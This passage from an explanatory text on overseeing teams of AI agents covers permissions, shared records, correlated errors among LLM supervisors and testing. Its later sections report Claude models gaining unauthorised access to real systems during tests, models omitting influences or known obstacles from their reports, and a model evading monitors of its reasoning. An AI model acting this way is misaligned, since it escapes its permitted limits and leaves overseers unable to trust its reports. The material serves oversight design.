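A permission that expires can stop a worker that no message can reach. Suppose the worker may run only while it holds a two-minute permission, which the monitor renews every 30 seconds. If the link breaks, the permission runs out within two minutes, and the worker finishes or reverses its current operation and stops. The database should also check the permission, because a script the worker has already started might otherwise continue. The worker's clock has to be reliable too, since a slow clock would let the worker keep running after the permission should have expired.

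A shorter permission stops the worker sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of renewals get lost, independently of each other. A two-minute permission lapses if three renewals in a row fail, which would happen about once every three days. If the permission lasts 30 seconds longer, four in a row have to fail, which would happen about once every two months.

Version numbers let the software catch commands and reports based on an outdated record. Each change to the record of pauses increases its version number by one, and each command or report includes the number of the version it relies on. In the original example, the monitor's pause might be version 41 and the lead's resume version 42. When the monitor sends the officer a report based on version 41, the software can detect that the report is out of date and return it. Version numbers wouldn't have stopped the lead from resuming,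 because the lead had the latest status and was missing only the reason for the pause.

An acknowledgement shows that a message arrived, but not that the recipient understood it or acted on it. An AI agent may not even have read it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings where each user has an agent and the agents share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than when one agent served everyone. Blocking agents from placing a food order until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than running the task again. With the shared budget, a designated leader and clear priorities were what helped, so a rule about reading messages won't work for every kind of team.

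Finally, software can refuse a command that relies on old information. The shop's table of beliefs already sets a maximum age for each belief, and the software could enforce it by rejecting the deletion if the lead last checked the worker's permissions more than a minute ago. One broken feed would then stop every controller from acting, so the rule should apply to "resume" and to deletions but not to "pause", which a controller should be able to give on a suspicion.

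### The argument between Cognition and Anthropic

Companies that build AI agents have disagreed about how much state the agents in a team can share. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams altogether in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (12 June 2025). In his example, an agent divides the job of copying the video game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both subagents the original request would help only partly, because each would still choose a visual style without seeing the other's choice.

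Yan drew two principles from this. Agents should share the full history of their work, not just individual messages, and every action carries implicit decisions that may conflict with another agent's. He recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a separate model to compress the history when a task gets very long.

A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a team of agents that worked. A lead agent divided a research question among subagents, which searched in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, the team outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent. The team was expensive to run because such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

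Several design choices kept the agents' models from diverging. The lead waited for each group of subagents to finish before continuing, which made coordination simpler, but it couldn't redirect a subagent halfway through, and one slow search could delay the whole system. Anthropic expected that letting agents run without waiting would be faster but would make their state harder to keep consistent. Subagents could also save their results as files and send the lead only a reference, so that no information was lost in retelling. When engineers updated the system, they moved work to the new version gradually, because running agents could be at any point in a task. Two versions may therefore be running at once, so the shop's platform labels each session with its version.

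The two companies disagreed less than Yan's title suggests. Anthropic also wrote that teams were a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding tasks. Its research agents mainly read, and two agents can read the same page without interfering with each other, while Yan's agents wrote code and had to make choices that fit together.

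Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that Cognition was successfully using a narrower kind of team, in which several agents contribute advice and only one makes changes. A manager agent can also divide a large job among child agents, but this took a lot of work to get right. Managers wrongly assumed that they shared state with their children, and children didn't pass on messages meant for other agents unless Cognition's engineers arranged it. These are errors in one controller's model of another, of the same kind as the shop monitor's belief that the worker was still paused.

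Yan also found an exception to his advice about sharing context. Devin's code reviewer worked best when it started without the coding agent's history, partly because a long history makes models less attentive and partly because a reviewer without that history questions decisions the coder took for granted. The reviewer catches an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58 percent of them are severe. Cognition sells both the coding agent and the reviewer, and it gives no figures for a reviewer with the full history, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Still, the finding suggests that a supervisor can have too much of the worker's context as well as too little.

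Anthropic's later advice is similar in some ways. Its April 2026 post recommends starting with a lead agent and subagents for most uses. In August, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported that agents cooperate efficiently when each treats the others as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

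But Anthropic has also gone further with agents that write in parallel. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes a feature of Anthropic's coding product that lets a lead agent and several teammates coordinate through a shared task list and a mailbox for direct messages. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked on one shared codebase without active human supervision. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, costing $20,000 in total, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system's kernel.

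Yan replies that demonstrations like this have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. The point is fair, and it applies to supervision too. A compiler can be tested by checking whether it builds Linux, but the shop's lead can't run a program to find out whether a pause was routine.

Yan attributes some of the communication problems to models having been trained in settings where they didn't need to message other agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. Better training should make agents more willing to share what they know, but it won't ensure that what they share is true, as the false belief in the Hugging Face attack showed.

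### A thousand agents and one database

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how a shared record can help a large team. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days. Several early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

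The project succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorems and their dependencies. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. The platform also stored each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so an agent could rely on a result without reading another agent's proof of it. Prove2Me also sped up checking, so the graph may not be the only reason the project succeeded.

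Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how 1,000 agents reproduced the result with general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the run in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 minor results from the earlier project. Within ten minutes, the lead agent set up five database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and registering finished work. The other 999 agents worked on separate copies of the code and merged their results into a common version.

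The lead first assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The lead then set aside 47 statements that the agents considered too hard for the time available and moved almost all the agents to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, agents increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for the lead. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1 percent, but the lead eventually assigned about 750 agents to it, and they divided it into 2,418 subtasks. The whole proof took 28.7 hours.

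The run had a lead, a shared record and agents that exchanged notes, so it combined all three arrangements to some degree. Revisiting old entries also mattered, because the team would have given up on a part it could finish if the lead had treated the 1 percent estimate as settled.

The success doesn't mean that a shared database will keep supervisors' models accurate. Lean checked every result, so an agent couldn't register a false proof as finished and mislead the other 999. The shop's comparison program could similarly check one fact, whether the copied records are complete. The agents also had a stronger model and a better starting point than in the failed early attempts, so it's hard to say how much the database contributed.

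### The Flag Game

*Flag Game* comes closest to a controlled comparison of the three arrangements. Pavlova and Tanaka, of Harvard and NTT Research, hide a picture of a national flag and give each agent a small piece of it. Some pieces identify the country and others fit several. The agents then exchange guesses in one of three ways:

- **Pairwise:** One randomly chosen agent sends a message to another, much like messages between peers.
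- **Broadcast:** Every agent sees all the current guesses in each round, much like a shared record.
- **Manager:** A manager that has no piece of the flag reads everyone's reports and decides, as in a hierarchy.

With eight agents, no arrangement was best for every model. All-GPT-4o teams did better than teams of the newer GPT-5.4 in pairwise exchanges but worse with broadcasts. In the manager design, replacing a GPT-4o manager with GPT-5.4 raised accuracy from about 48 to 57 percent without changing the other agents. Instructions mattered even more. In one broadcast experiment, telling agents how to weigh their peers' reports raised the average share of correct final answers from 54 to 81 percent, though all agents had access to the reports either way. In pairwise exchanges, encouraging agents too strongly to rely on their peers made them spread mistakes.

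Pavlova and Tanaka also varied the number of agents in pairwise teams of GPT-4o. Accuracy rose up to 16 agents and then fell. Small teams often agreed on the wrong country. Larger teams did so less often, but more of them split into two camps, one for the right country and one for a plausible rival. In one game with the French flag, a team of four had too little evidence, a team of 16 agreed on France, and a team of 64 split between France and Peru.

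Their mathematical model suggests why. Suppose a piece of the flag points clearly to the right country with probability a, and clearly to the rival with probability b. The chance that nobody in a team of N has a piece pointing to the right country is (1 − a)ᴺ, and for the rival it is (1 − b)ᴺ. In one of their illustrations, a is about 0.29 and b about 0.16:

| Team size | Nobody has clear evidence for the right country | Nobody has clear evidence for the rival |
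|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 64 | Almost 0% | 0.002% |

A large team almost always contains agents with convincing evidence on both sides. These agents keep their beliefs and keep repeating them, so the undecided agents never settle. Missing evidence doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy, because the model reproduces the fall only if undecided agents also lean towards the rival when the two sides are fairly equal. Pavlova and Tanaka assumed that tendency instead of measuring it.

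The number 16 comes from one older model, one task and one way of communicating, so it isn't a limit for other teams. On Fermat's Last Theorem, 1,000 agents worked together and used Lean to settle every dispute. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their observations directly to working teams. The flag also never changes during a game, so the experiment measures how well agents combine evidence, not how quickly they notice that an old belief has become false.

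In another experiment, more relevant to correcting errors, they replaced the pieces held by one-eighth of the agents with a piece that clearly identified the flag, then let the team talk for ten rounds. Accuracy improved by 40 percent on average with eight agents but by only about 17 percent with 128, although the same share of agents had the decisive evidence. A designer therefore can't assume that the truth will spread through a large team that relies on messages between peers just because some agents know it.

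## Stopping supervisors from making the same mistake

Shared records and messages help supervisors act on the same facts, but they can also spread one mistake to everyone. If the lead, the monitor and the officer rely on a false entry that says the copied records are complete, all three will allow the deletion. Supervisors that run on the same AI model may also misread a script in the same way, even without communicating. In both cases, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because whatever misled one probably misled the others.

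A common-cause error is a single cause that makes several supervisors wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two relevant ways that teams of AI agents fail. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. A designer has to deal with both, because separating the supervisors while they judge prevents conformity but doesn't remove any weaknesses they learned in training.

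### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a common cause weakens a group of backups. Suppose three supervisors each miss a share Q of dangerous steps. A fraction β of those misses comes from a cause that makes all three miss, and the rest are independent. The chance that all three miss the same step is about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

βQ is the chance that the common cause occurs. (1 − β)Q is the chance that one supervisor misses the step for a reason of its own, and it is cubed because all three have to do so. If Q is 10 percent and β is 30 percent, the result is 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3 percent. With fully independent supervisors, it would be 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

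| Number of supervisors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30 percent of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |

Adding more than two supervisors barely helps, because the result can't fall below βQ however many there are. Halving β to 15 percent cuts the figure for three supervisors to about 1.6 percent.

The common cause also affects the choice between voting rules. With independent supervisors, the cautious rule, which lets any one of them stop the worker, was better than a majority vote if one accident did more harm than about 2,100 needless stops. With β at 30 percent, 3.0 percent of dangerous steps go ahead under the cautious rule and 4.4 percent under a majority vote. The cautious rule therefore prevents fewer extra accidents than it did with independent supervisors, and the break-even point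 rises to about 4,100, assuming that wrong objections are still independent. The cautious rule would still be better for protecting the shop's only customer records.

The model is a simplification, since a real cause might mislead two supervisors and not the third. Engineers developed it for hardware, but *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to software in digital control systems. The paper describes a common-cause failure as having both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to that cause. In the shop, the cause might be a gap in one AI model's training, and the coupling would be the decision to run both the lead and the monitor on that AI model. The company can't easily fix the training, but it can run the lead and the monitor on different AI models.

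Engineers without failure data often estimate β by scoring a system's defences on a standard checklist, which tends to give a cautious figure. These checklists reflect older technology, so a direct test is better for AI supervisors. The shop could plant 1,000 dangerous steps in test scripts. If each supervisor misses about 100 and all three miss the same 30, β is about 30 percent. The test has to be large to give a precise estimate. With 1,000 steps, the 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from about 20 to 43 percent. With only 100 steps, three of them missed by all three supervisors, it would run from about 6 to 85 percent. The test may also underestimate β, because the people who plant the steps can include only dangers they have thought of.

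### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. For 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture, and it also rose with accuracy. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and their errors were also highly correlated.

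Counting identical wrong answers works for multiple-choice questions but not for approvals, because two supervisors that both wrongly approve a deletion have necessarily given the same answer. For approvals, a designer needs to know how often the supervisors are both wrong about the same request.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for the agreement between models that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent by chance. If they actually match on 91 percent, they score 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The paper's own measure, CAPA, refines this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each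 option.

They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, because accurate models also resemble accurate judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar bias and explain that it arises because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The shop's monitor could therefore be too lenient with a worker that runs on a similar model.

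Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. They caution that their results are correlations and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

The problem seems to continue in newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about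 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that the judges are always wrong on the same items. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or 2.6. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer could be a reasonable minority opinion. But the figure was also low, at 2.0, on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, where the nine judges' majority was right 93 percent of the time.

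Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. One set of 400 comparisons covered general tasks, and another set of 300 concerned safety. The first three columns of figures are for the general tasks:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Majority accuracy, general | Majority accuracy, safety |
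|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were the most accurate on general tasks, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong for 3 percent of the comparisons, three judges that answer those comparisons correctly will all be marked wrong, which would account for more than a third of their 8 percent error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10 percent of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten judges built from the small models, but a faulty key matters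 more for judges that make few errors of their own.

In the beta-factor model, the correlation between two supervisors' misses is β(1 − Q)/(1 − βQ). The earlier example, with β at 30 percent and Q at 10 percent, has a correlation of 0.28. A correlation of 0.56 and an error rate of 8 percent give a β of about 58 percent. If that held for the shop's supervisors, about 4.6 percent of dangerous steps would get past all three, instead of the 0.05 percent expected if their misses were independent.

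That conversion is only a rough guide, because correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three supervisors each miss ten of 100 faults, and every pair has exactly one miss in common, so the correlation between each pair is zero. If all three pairs share the same miss, all three supervisors miss that fault. If each pair shares a different miss, every fault is caught by at least one supervisor.

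The gap also appears in practice. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, about two and a half times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent. A vote can't produce a right answer that no voter gave, so the rate at which all the models fail limits how accurate any voting rule can be. Accidents get past the cautious rule at the same rate, so the shop should count these joint failures directly.

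### Whether to use different models

The obvious remedy is to give supervisors different models, instructions and evidence. Several experiments support using different models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that five samples on a forecasting question worked best when divided among four models rather than all taken from one. Chen also found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from a single model when quality was similar.

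Combining several versions of a program can prevent many failures, but still fewer than if the versions failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises two experiments with AI-written software. In one, a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their failures were independent, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

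But using different developers doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs were each made up of judges from different families, with Claude and Gemini the most similar at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, worth 1.9 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Models with different names may also be related. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking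 the two.

Different instructions seem to help even less. When Kohli changed the wording of the prompt, the order of the answer options or the amount of randomness in the models' answers, the nine judges were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9.

Giving supervisors different evidence may be more promising, but these studies can't show how much it helps because the judges in each comparison worked from the same material. In the shop, the monitor could read the script while a comparison program counts the records in both databases. The program doesn't rely on the monitor's reading of the code, so it could find a missing record that several AI agents overlooked. But an error in the specification could still affect both. If the written requirement leaves out orders from the last hour, every supervisor that follows it will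 ignore them, whichever model it uses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that, in software generally, varied models can help catch departures from a specification but not mistakes in the specification itself.

A supervisor chosen because it differs most from the others may be a weak one. Adding five small models to the six frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to. Yet the mixed group did slightly worse than the three leading models on general tasks, by about seven comparisons out of 400, and slightly better on safety, by about ten out of 300. Neither difference is strong evidence. A single good judge may also beat a panel. On a second set of sentence pairs, Kohli's panel was right 77.7 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2 percent. A company would need a set of trusted answers to know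 in advance which judge is best.

Whether a weaker supervisor is worth adding depends on the decision rule. Suppose the shop has one supervisor that misses 10 percent of dangerous steps. If it adds an equally good one that shares half of those misses, both will miss about 5 percent of dangerous steps. If it adds a weaker one that misses 30 percent, but independently, both will miss only 3 percent. The weaker supervisor is the better addition if a single objection is enough to stop the worker. But if it wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless steps instead of 2 percent, it will cause about 7,800 more needless stops in 100,000 steps. In a majority vote, several weak supervisors could also outvote a strong one that is right.

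Supervisors with different models may also interpret the same words differently. One might report that the copy is "verified" because both databases contain the same number of records, while another uses the word only after comparing their contents. The lead would see two identical reports and wouldn't know that the supervisors had checked different things. The company should therefore write one definition for each short fact that controllers need to hold identically, and require every model to use it. An error in that definition could lead every supervisor to make the same mistake, so people should review it with particular care.

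The best approach is to choose supervisors by measured errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the existing judge. Accuracy improved more when the models made different errors, by 10 points in the least similar arrangement and 3 in the most similar. The study compared only six arrangements, so this is suggestive at most. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) selects models by scoring candidates on a test set for accuracy and for how much their errors overlap. The shop would have to repeat such a test after every model update, because two supervisors that made different mistakes before may now make the same ones.

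### Judging separately before comparing

Supervisors can share facts without sharing conclusions. For an irreversible command such as the deletion, the shop could use this procedure:

1. **Share observations and their sources.** The shared record contains the script, the number of records in each database, the time of each count and an identifier for each check, so that nobody counts one check twice. Opinions such as "the copy looks fine" stay out.
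2. **Get some evidence separately.** At least one supervisor queries the databases itself, in case the shared observations are wrong.
3. **Record a first judgment.** Each supervisor writes down its verdict, its confidence and the observations behind it. The software hides these entries until everyone has finished. It also hides the worker's own explanation, which could influence the reviewers.
4. **Reveal and compare.** The software shows all the verdicts at once, and each supervisor can still see its own first answer.
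5. **Discuss the evidence.** If the verdicts differ, the worker waits in its safe state. A supervisor that changes its verdict names the observation that persuaded it, and its first verdict stays in the record.

Supervisors can work on step 3 in parallel, so the delay is the time the slowest one needs. The procedure applies only to the deletion, and any supervisor can still pause the worker immediately.

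No experiment here tests the whole procedure, but several are relevant to parts of it. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents debated moral dilemmas, answering either simultaneously or in turn. When they took turns, the GPT model strongly tended to follow verdicts already given in the same round (odds ratio 9.2). The odds ratio was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, which means almost no effect for Claude. Hiding the verdicts in step 3 would therefore have a large effect on some models and very little on others.

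Keeping each supervisor's first answer in view may matter too. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent completed a statement alone and then faced a majority that unanimously disagreed. When the researchers hid or removed the agent's earlier answer, one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in 89 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. The researchers also found, from the models' internal activity, that agents that gave in still represented their original premise. A count taken after the discussion can therefore overstate agreement, so the first verdicts are worth keeping.

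The most direct evidence on working separately comes from Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*. They gave teams of agents 11 optimisation tasks, such as packing circles into a space, where a program could score every solution. Some teams used one model throughout, while others mixed Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. After agents read one another's full solutions, the average difference between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 on the researchers' scale. The table shows how much each way of working changed the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with generating solutions independently:

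| Way of working | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| A reviewer criticises and another agent refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Agents work separately, then one combines the results | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Reading full solutions helped teams that used one model but hurt mixed teams, which lost the variety that made them useful. Only the design with separate first attempts avoided this loss. The effects are small, the main experiment had five runs per condition, and the models are now old. In a separate experiment, most of the measured benefit of mixing models disappeared when Ann and colleagues left out one task. Finding a good solution also differs from judging whether a deletion is safe, so the result supports step 3 only moderately.

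The same study offers a hint for step 5. In one task, a solution fails if the chosen items are too heavy, and an agent could easily see which item to remove. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two of ten for teams using one model. In another task, finding the fault meant searching many combinations of numbers. Mixed teams succeeded in none of the ten runs, compared with six for teams using one model. A supervisor that objects to the deletion should therefore point to something the others can check, such as a particular order missing from the copy, and not just warn that the copy may be unreliable.

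## Detecting disagreement and judging whether the structure is safe enough

The supervisors can't each judge every command independently and then compare verdicts, so most of the shop's commands will rest on beliefs that nobody has compared. The designer therefore needs routine checks that find mismatched beliefs while the system runs. Tests before launch can measure how quickly the supervisors would notice a mismatch and make the work safe.

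### Asking every controller the same questions

Endsley developed a method for measuring pilots' situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers freeze a flight simulation at a random moment, blank the displays and ask the pilot about the situation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's data.

Ordinary software could do something similar with the shop's agents. At random times, it would copy each agent's context, ask all the copies the same questions, and compare their answers with one another and with the facts. It would question copies because questioning a working agent might prompt it to look up something it would otherwise have overlooked.

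The questions can come from the shop's table of beliefs. They should refer to an exact time, because two answers given a minute apart can differ and both be right. "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer, since a guess would hide missing information. Just before the deletion, the answers might have been:

| Question | Lead | Monitor | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the worker running? | Yes | No | Yes |
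| Why did the monitor pause it? | Routine check | Dangerous deletion | Dangerous deletion |
| Who will check the copy before the deletion? | The monitor | The lead | Nobody |

The software can check the list of active programs to find out whether the worker is running, and the monitor's own record to find the reason for the pause. No sensor shows who will check the copy, but the gap is clear from the agents' answers because each says the other will do it.

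The software should also log every command that reverses or blocks another controller's command, with the time, the reason and the version of the record that each controller relied on. This log can expose disagreements about facts that nobody thought to ask about. The lead and the monitor can also agree on every fact but still conflict because they weigh speed and caution differently. Better information won't settle those conflicts, so they need a rule about authority. The log won't show when each controller has left a check to the other, so the shop needs the questions too.

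### Disagreement, shared error and lateness

When controllers give different answers about a simple fact, at least one of them is wrong. The designer can trace how each controller got its answer and fix the cause, such as a missing message, a late update or an ambiguous word.

Comparing the controllers' answers can't reveal an error they all share, so agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. If asked, the models and the people running the tests would probably all have said that the tests were isolated, but attempting a connection that should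 have failed would have shown that they weren't.

The models may also have interpreted evidence that they were online in ways that preserved their initial belief that they were not. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, attributes this suggestion to Anthropic's initial analysis, which also covered an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The design of the tests made this easier, since at least one fictional target shared its name with a real website. More feedback might therefore not have corrected the belief.

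Anthropic's fixes depend less on what the model believes. Software now monitors for unexpected internet access in real time, blocks the command before it runs, ends the test and notifies a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to verify that the test is isolated before it begins.

If the controllers are right but learn the facts too late, the fix is to shorten the response. Suppose the shop's routine check runs every 60 seconds. Once it finds a mismatch, the supervisors take 12 seconds to decide on a pause and the worker takes 15 seconds to reach a safe state. The wait for the next check varies from 0 to 60 seconds and averages 30, so the average response takes 57 seconds. If the deletion starts 60 seconds after the mismatch arises, the average response is in time, but the response is too late whenever the wait is longer than 33 seconds, which is 45 percent of the time. The designer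 should therefore look at the slowest responses as well as the average. Running the check immediately before any deletion would remove the wait.

### Stated beliefs and actual behaviour

These checks rely on the agents' own answers, and the beliefs an AI system states may not be the ones that drive its actions. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how one of the company's models correctly added 36 and 59. When researchers asked the model to explain its method, it described carrying the one, the standard school method, but its internal activity showed two parallel calculations, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out the last digit.

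Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, and a hint in a quiz differs from a belief about a database, so these rates don't apply directly to the shop.

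Newer models still leave things out of their reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, a document describing the models' abilities and risks. OpenAI found both models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but doubts that this will last. These findings compare one model with another, so they don't measure how often a report is incomplete.

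If a report doesn't mention an obstacle, the reader can't tell whether there was none or the writer left it out. The shop's reports should therefore have a separate required entry for each known danger, such as whether any orders are missing from the copy. An entry can still be false, so the software should check it against the databases where it can.

A designer can also test whether a belief affects a command. The software makes two copies of the lead's context that differ only in why the monitor paused the worker, which is a routine check in one and a dangerous deletion in the other. If the lead resumes the worker equally often with both copies over many runs, the reason isn't affecting its decision, even if it can explain the reason well. If the rates differ, the lead is using the information in that situation, though perhaps not in others.

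### Tests before use

Before the agents touch live records, the company can introduce faults in the isolated test environment. It should measure separately how long any controller takes to detect the fault and how long it then takes to make the work safe. If detection is slow, the controllers need better feedback, and if the delay comes after detection, they need a faster decision or a faster way to stop.

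The tester creates a known discrepancy by removing ten orders from the copied records and then marking the records as complete. The test ends when the worker reaches a safe state or deletes the old records. The tester should repeat this for every row in the table of beliefs, first altering one controller's information at a time to see whether the controllers notice a disagreement, then altering everyone's to see whether any controller compares the shared belief with the process.

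To test the effect of a delayed message, the tester holds back the monitor's reason for pausing the worker. The tester tries delays of one second, 30 seconds and then five minutes to find the shortest one that leads to an unsafe command. If the lead resumes the worker when no reason has arrived after 30 seconds, a message that normally takes 20 seconds leaves little margin.

**A new model version.** The tester replaces the worker's model, then the monitor's, then both, and repeats the other tests each time. Carlucci and colleagues derive two requirements that fit this test. Safeguards must always match the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they cover.

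Small tests can miss a serious change after a monitor is replaced. Suppose the old monitor caught 90 of 100 planted faults and the new one catches 80 of another 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Giving both monitors the same faults makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can look at the faults that only one of them caught. Some runs should contain no fault, since a monitor that pauses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

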